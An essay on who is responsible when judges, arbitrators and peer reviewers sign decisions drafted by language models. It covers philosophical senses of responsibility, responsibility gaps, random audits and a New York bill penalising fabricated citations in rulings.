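A right to refuse is easiest to justify in arbitration, because the parties chose the arbitrator and can write a ban into their agreement. It also works reasonably well in peer review, where many ICML authors required reviewers who had accepted the conference's ban on using language models. But some of those reviewers used models anyway, so their acceptance didn't guarantee that they would comply.

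Litigants cannot choose their judge or veto a law clerk. If they could veto a judge's use of AI, and one side refused it while the other wanted a quick ruling, the court would have to favour one of them. A general veto would also cover harmless uses, such as correcting a judge's spelling. Limiting the veto to AI drafts of the reasons and AI assessments of the evidence would avoid that problem, but the court would still have to favour one side when the parties disagreed.

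A right to refuse is most justified in criminal cases, where the state is the opposing party and its interest in a faster ruling is weaker than an accused person's interest in having a judge consider the evidence. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, has himself objected to using the tool on motions that could decide whether someone goes to prison. But a prisoner who refused might wait longer in a court with a backlog, so the right would be worth little unless the court guaranteed that prisoners who refused would keep their place in the queue.

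## Who is responsible when nobody can show who wrote the decision?

If a judge drafts with a model, tells nobody and leaves no trace, no rule that depends on proving who wrote the reasons can be enforced against them. Someone may still be responsible for the decision, because "responsible" has several meanings, and some depend much less than others on knowing who wrote the reasons.

### Four senses of "responsible"

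Suppose a landlord sues a tenant for unpaid rent, and the tenant says the landlord agreed over the phone to reduce it. The judge does not believe the tenant and orders him to pay. The main reason given in her judgment is that his account of the call changed between his written statement and his evidence in court. A language model drafted that passage from the case file, and the judge signed it.

Deciding the case was the judge's job. In 1968 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility" and called the kind that comes with an office "role-responsibility". The judge's role-responsibility is easy to establish, because the court's records show who heard the case.

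In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), part of a later debate about moral responsibility, the philosopher David Shoemaker argues that our moral practices also contain the three distinct conceptions of responsibility in its title. Something is attributable to a person if it reflects who that person is as an agent. For a judgment, this depends on whether the reasons are the judge's own, whoever typed them. A reason is hers if she noticed the change in the tenant's story during the hearing and asked the model to put it into words, but not if she first saw it in the draft and signed without checking.

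Answerability means being obliged and able to explain and defend a decision. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, treats the ability to explain oneself as the most basic kind of responsibility. Someone asked "Why did you do that?" can offer a justification, meaning good reasons for the act, or an excuse, meaning good reasons for the state of mind that led to it. Even a bad answer counts if it gives reasons. A man who says that the wind blew him sideways gives only a cause, and Gardner says he explains himself away. A judge who explains why she disbelieved the tenant by saying that the model wrote the passage is doing something similar. If she says she was exhausted and trusted the draft, she has offered an excuse for signing it, but she still hasn't said why she disbelieved the tenant.

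Accountability here means being liable to sanction. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes it as a relationship between a person and a forum, such as a court or a parliament, in which the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the person may face consequences.

| Sense | Question in the tenant's case | The judge noticed the change herself | The judge signed the draft unread |
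|---|---|---|---|
| Role-responsibility | Whose job was it to decide? | Hers | Hers |
| Attributability | Is the reason her own? | Yes | No |
| Answerability | Can she explain why she disbelieved him? | Yes | Only by working out an explanation afterwards |
| Accountability | Can anyone make her face consequences? | Only if someone finds a fault | Only if someone finds a fault |

Accountability is the same in both versions, although the tenant has a real complaint in only one of them.

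Philosophers disagree about whether these are separate kinds of responsibility. Smith (2012), in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that answerability is the only kind. On her account, blaming someone always means demanding a justification, at least implicitly, and accountability is answerability where a person has broken an obligation to others. If she is right, a system that punishes signers without asking for their reasons leaves out the most important part of holding them responsible.

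Smith adds that people can be answerable for something without remembering their reasons, as long as there were reasons that one could fairly expect them to defend. A judge who has forgotten a case after three years is still answerable for how she decided it. But if she signed a draft without reading it, she has no reasons for the ruling to recall and can defend only her decision to sign.

### Does the signature settle it?

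The simplest position is that whoever signs a decision is responsible for all of it, so it doesn't matter who wrote the text. Birss and McNall both took this position in England. The office that administers the US federal courts takes it too, and told Grassley that judges are accountable for all the work they perform with AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

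This position has the advantages that it needs no detector or definition of AI, gives signers a reason to check, and stops them from blaming a tool. An example from Gardner supports it. If A pushes B, and B falls onto C, B may seem no more responsible for C's fall than a falling fridge would be, but if B could have prevented it by shouting a warning, we can fairly ask why he didn't. Likewise, a judge who signs a bad draft could always have read it first.

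The position works well when somebody can find a fault in a decision and a forum will act on it, but badly for discretionary decisions. Suppose the law allows a sentence of two to four years, and an appeal court will intervene only if the sentence is clearly unreasonable. A model proposes three years and writes suitable reasons. An appeal would not show whether the judge considered the sentence or copied it, because the court would uphold it either way. If every judge signed the model's proposals, the sentences might look consistent, but a defendant whose circumstances called for two years would lose the chance that somebody would notice. The same problem arises when a judge decides which witness to believe or an examiner decides whether an essay deserves 62 or 66.

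Usually only the editor knows a peer reviewer's name, and an editor who finds a review suspiciously empty seldom does more than stop inviting the reviewer. ICML went much further in 2026, but it relied on hidden phrases to detect the use of a model. The reviewers' acceptance of responsibility would not have been enough to identify whom to punish.

Arbitrators do sign their awards, but courts don't correct most of their mistakes. Concern for their reputations gives them some reason to be careful, since lawyers tell each other about them and nobody has to appoint the same arbitrator twice. But many awards are confidential, so the people choosing an arbitrator often can't read that arbitrator's earlier ones.

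In all these cases the signer is responsible in a sense that nobody can act on. Government ministers sometimes resign over mistakes by officials they have never met. This convention is useful, but nobody takes the resignation as evidence that the minister made the decision. Likewise, the parties can learn from a signature whom to blame, but not whether that person considered their case.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

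A more pessimistic position starts from a paper about machines that learn. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), noted that people traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. The argument then runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it.
2. Neither the makers nor the operators of a learning machine can, in principle, predict its behaviour.
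3. So it is not fair to hold any of them responsible for it.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

The argument has some force for a self-driving car, which may hit someone before anybody can intervene, but much less for an AI draft, which has no effect until a person signs it. The judge can't predict what the model will write, but she can read the draft before she signs. The model's unpredictability therefore excuses her only for faults that a careful reader with the case file would have missed. An intern's unannounced use of ChatGPT complicates this, since the judge may not know that the draft needs that kind of care. But judges had reasons to check interns' work long before ChatGPT was released.

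Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that there may be gaps in blame but deny that they are a problem. They argue that people accept that a bridge can collapse without anyone being at fault, provided the builders took all reasonable precautions and kept the risk to each person as low as technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that this assumes what is in dispute, because nobody has settled what reasonable precautions with AI are. Reasonable care in writing a judgment plainly includes looking up the cases, but there is no standard for how long a judge should think about a witness. The comparison also fails because people crossing a bridge want only that it stays up, while a litigant may want a person to make the decision, however reliable the alternative.

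Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's own answer is that Matthias described only one gap out of four.

- A culpability gap exists when something goes wrong and nobody deserves the blame. For decisions this should be rare, because somebody signs.
- A moral accountability gap opens when people become less able to explain their own conduct to one another. Their example is a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from an opaque system. The judge who signed unread is in the same position with the tenant.
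- A public accountability gap means that citizens cannot get an explanation from public bodies, partly because software has moved discretion to programmers and contractors whose work outsiders rarely see. Litigants would have had no way of noticing, for example, the supplier's update that changed how the Québec court's agents behaved.
- An active responsibility gap means that people who build or use AI don't recognise what they owe to others, or do recognise it and lack the ability or motivation to act on it. Many of the overworked ICML reviewers who broke a ban they had accepted seem to fit this description.

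They also point out that such gaps are older than AI. In a large organisation, so many people may contribute to a bad outcome that no single one deserves the blame, which scholars call the problem of many hands. They propose designing the whole arrangement of people and software for "meaningful human control", so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and suits what people can do. In a court, that might mean software that drafts only after the judge has recorded a provisional view, and a caseload that leaves her time to read the draft.

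This is more useful for designing a court's own tools than for judging a suspected ghostwritten decision. In Matthias's cases, everybody knows that a machine was involved and no person deserves the blame, whereas a judge who secretly signs an unread draft does deserve the blame, but nobody else knows it. A more explainable model would not supply the missing evidence of what the judge did.

### Will a clerk take the blame?

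When responsibility is unclear, blame may fall on whoever was closest to the mistake. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. It later emerged that the managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that set off the accident and chosen not to shut the reactor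 down. Newspapers reported human error by the operators.

The intern in Neals's chambers only partly resembles those operators. The intern broke the rules by choosing to use ChatGPT, but an intern does not decide when a judge's opinion goes on the public record, and Neals had banned AI only verbally. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California who trains other judges in AI, told Bloomberg Government that students now arrive in chambers having learned to write with these tools and may assume that using them is fine. So part of the failure was in supervision. Wingate traced the errors in his ruling to a law clerk, which raises the same concern. Neither judge denied responsibility for his ruling, but readers of their letters learn more about what a junior did wrong than about what the judge read before signing.

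Holding the signer responsible for everything protects clerks and interns, but it can put the blame on signers who also have little control over the errors. The court attorneys in Los Angeles who spend about four minutes on each default judgment didn't choose that pace. If a court gave such people software that proposed outcomes and then raised their targets, some errors would be almost inevitable, and the person who clicked "approve" would get the blame. The administrators who set the targets and the supplier who sold the software would have had more control over the error rate, but they would not be held responsible because they hadn't signed anything.

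### Is signing without thinking the real wrong?

A third position is that the decision-maker wrongs the parties by signing a decision without thinking it through, because the parties had a right to a person's judgement.

This position explains some cases better than authorship does. A judge who decides the tenant's case by tossing a coin wrongs him, even if she then writes careful reasons herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a responsible person, as a first approximation, as one whose behaviour arises in the right way from the exercise of certain powers and capacities. The judge never exercised the capacity for which the state appointed her. The position also fits the rule in *Morgan* that the one who decides must hear, and it doesn't depend on AI, since a judge can sign a clerk's draft just as blindly.

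Even if a model decides more accurately than a judge, that does not justify telling the parties that a judge will decide and then giving them the model's decision. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 90% of contested rent cases and judges do so in 85%. A tenant who cared only about the result would choose the model, which is a reason to offer it to him openly, as the American Arbitration Association does with its construction disputes. If he had known that a model would decide, he might have settled, hired a different lawyer or argued his case differently.

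It is harder to say how much thought a decision-maker owes. Judges have always signed routine orders after a glance, and an uncontested debt doesn't need a day's reflection. The duty has to grow with what the parties dispute and what they stand to lose. A reasonable minimum for a contested case is that the signer has read the reasons, knows the losing side's best argument, and was prepared to change the outcome. McNall's handling of the British tax appeals would easily meet this minimum, and so would a judge who has a model draft everything and then challenges its reasoning.

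The most serious objection is that nobody can observe whether a judge thought about a case, so a failure to think will go unpunished more often than an invented citation. But people who have thought about a case can normally discuss it. Their answers are imperfect evidence, because a judge could study the file after a complaint and then defend the decision fluently. Even so, this suggests looking for evidence that the decision-maker engaged with the case, and worrying less about who wrote the sentences.

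### What could replace proof of authorship?

Conferences could question reviewers much as examiners question a candidate in an oral thesis examination. An area chair could call a reviewer for five minutes and ask one question about the paper that the review didn't cover. Doing this for all 53,000 or so reviews under ICML's ban would take about 4,400 hours, but a random 2% would take under 90. The reviewer would stay anonymous to the authors, and an honest reviewer who had forgotten the paper could ask for a few minutes to look at it again.

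Questioning judges after they decide is riskier, for the reason Frankfurter gave in 1941. If losing parties could do it, rich and persistent litigants would do it most, and a judge might start to favour whichever side was likelier to make trouble. It is safer to question judges before they decide. California's tentative rulings let lawyers attack a judge's provisional reasoning at a hearing, where a judge who has not grasped it will struggle. This takes court time, and a judge may become attached to a tentative view, especially one that a model suggested. On a panel, colleagues can question one another without breaking the secrecy of deliberation, but a judge or arbitrator sitting alone has nobody to do this.

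A judge who announces the result and the main reasons orally at the end of the hearing has little opportunity to get them from a model, and the parties can hear whether she followed their arguments. A model could then help with a written version, which anyone could compare with the recording. But ruling immediately leaves less time for reflection, and even a minute of it made the judges in Liu's experiments less easily swayed by irrelevant facts. Immediate oral rulings are also unsuitable for long commercial disputes, and a judge who adjourns for an hour before speaking could still read out a model's text.

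Courts could require judges to keep their notes, drafts and any exchanges with a model, sealed unless a senior judge found good reason to open them. But deliberation needs some privacy. Judges try out arguments they later reject, and a judge who expects others to read those attempts may stop making them, or make them somewhere that keeps no record. On a panel, opening one judge's file would also reveal the other judges' views.

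A cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file, could reduce this drawback. Changing one letter of the file changes the string completely, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. Before using a model, a judge could write half a page giving her provisional result and main reasons, add random characters so that nobody could guess the text, and lodge only the hash with the court. The court would learn nothing about her deliberations. If someone later made a serious accusation, she could show the note to a senior judge, who could confirm that it matched the hash. This would prove that the note existed when she lodged the hash, but not that the reasoning was her own, since a model could have written the note too.

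**Random audits.** Losing parties complain about decisions they dislike, and the public hears about errors that somebody happened to notice. A random sample avoids both kinds of selection, and nobody has to accuse the judges whose rulings it contains. If a court audits a share q of its rulings, the chance of auditing at least one of k ghostwritten rulings is:

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If 2% of decisions are audited, a judge who signs 10 unread drafts a year has an 18% chance that an auditor will look at one of them, and a judge who signs 100 has an 87% chance. People who do this habitually therefore face a much higher risk than people who did it once in a bad week, which seems right. But auditors still need evidence, so audits depend on records or interviews. Auditors can also examine the quality of decisions, as they did in the audit of default judgments in Los Angeles.

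Audits carry the greatest risk to judicial independence. A minister who can have a judge's drafts opened can use a check for AI as a pretext to punish an unpopular ruling. The auditors would have to be other judges, who would choose cases at random and report only on whether the judge had considered the case, not on whether the result was right. Outsiders would then have to trust judges to audit one another, and the reaction to the Peggie inquiry suggests that many won't.

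**Duties to verify.** The least burdensome substitute is a rule that someone must check every source and record that they did. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told Bloomberg Government that his staff must clear new AI tools with him and check the tools' output against a legal database. He also estimated that a 130-page decision he wrote unaided in ten months would have taken about two with an AI-assisted draft, including checking. Verification is therefore a small burden even for judges who draft with a model.

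New York's courts require lawyers to document their check of every citation, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026). Courts could require the same of judges' chambers without exposing deliberations, because a list of who looked up which citation, and when, doesn't reveal how the judge reached the result. For the same reason, the list can't show whether the judge thought about the case at all.

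### Punishing the defect

On 16 November 2026, New York state senator Michelle Hinchey introduced S.10741, a bill that would let the state punish judges for fabricated citations without proving that AI was involved. A judge who knowingly or recklessly included, relied on or adopted fabricated legal authority in a ruling would commit misconduct, according to the Post-Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026). Despite the article's headline, using AI would not in itself be misconduct.

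The bill covers only material fabrications, those that could affect the legal analysis, the outcome or a party's substantial rights. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bill Targets Judges Who Use Fabricated Legal Sources* (2026), a blog post summarising the text, seriously false descriptions of real sources also count. Good-faith interpretations of the law and trivial slips do not count. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct, which can publicly admonish judges or remove them, would have to consider how many fabrications there were, whether they affected the result, what training and checking procedures applied, and whether the judge corrected the errors promptly or repeated them. It could also refer a finding of misconduct to the state Assembly, which could consider impeachment.

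The commission would not have to find out who or what invented a case, so nobody would need to argue about AI. If a judge copied a false quotation from a colleague's email, as Kemp apparently did in Scotland, the question in New York would be whether it was reckless not to look it up. To show that a judge acted "recklessly", the commission would need evidence about her conduct, but evidence of checking is much easier to find than evidence of authorship. A judge could still try to blame a junior by saying that a trusted clerk had assured her the citations were sound, and the commission would have to decide whether relying on that was reckless.

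New York's courts already treat the people who appear before them in much this way. The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* recounts that in January 2026 a state appeal court fined a lawyer and a litigant over filings that contained 23 fabricated cases. According to Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026), Hinchey believes that no other US law makes judges answer for the harm they do by relying on AI. She plans to press for the bill in the 2027 session. In mid-November it was with the Senate's Rules Committee, and the commission had said only that it was reviewing the text.

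The bill would not cover every error in the cases that inspired it. If a New York judge issued an order like Wingate's, the bill would cover the non-existent case and the phrases wrongly attributed to the statute. An invented fact can do as much damage to the people concerned as an invented precedent, but the bill apparently would not cover the invented plaintiffs or the sworn statements from people who appear nowhere in the file, because these are not legal authority. The same apparently applies to the two statements that Neals's opinion wrongly attributed to CorMedix's side.

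The process would also weaken judicial independence somewhat, because the commission would have to reassess the judge's legal reasoning, normally an appeal court's job, to decide whether a fabrication affected the result. A losing party could also complain that the judge had described a precedent falsely when the two of them merely disagreed about its meaning. The exception for good-faith interpretation should stop most such complaints from succeeding, but judges would still have to answer them.

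The bill will become less useful as software improves, because a judge whose tools quote only real cases could comply with it while signing every draft unread. The judge in the tenant's case would have nothing to fear from the commission. Her judgment contains no invented authority, and if the tenant's story did change, the reason it gives, which she signed without reading, is also true.
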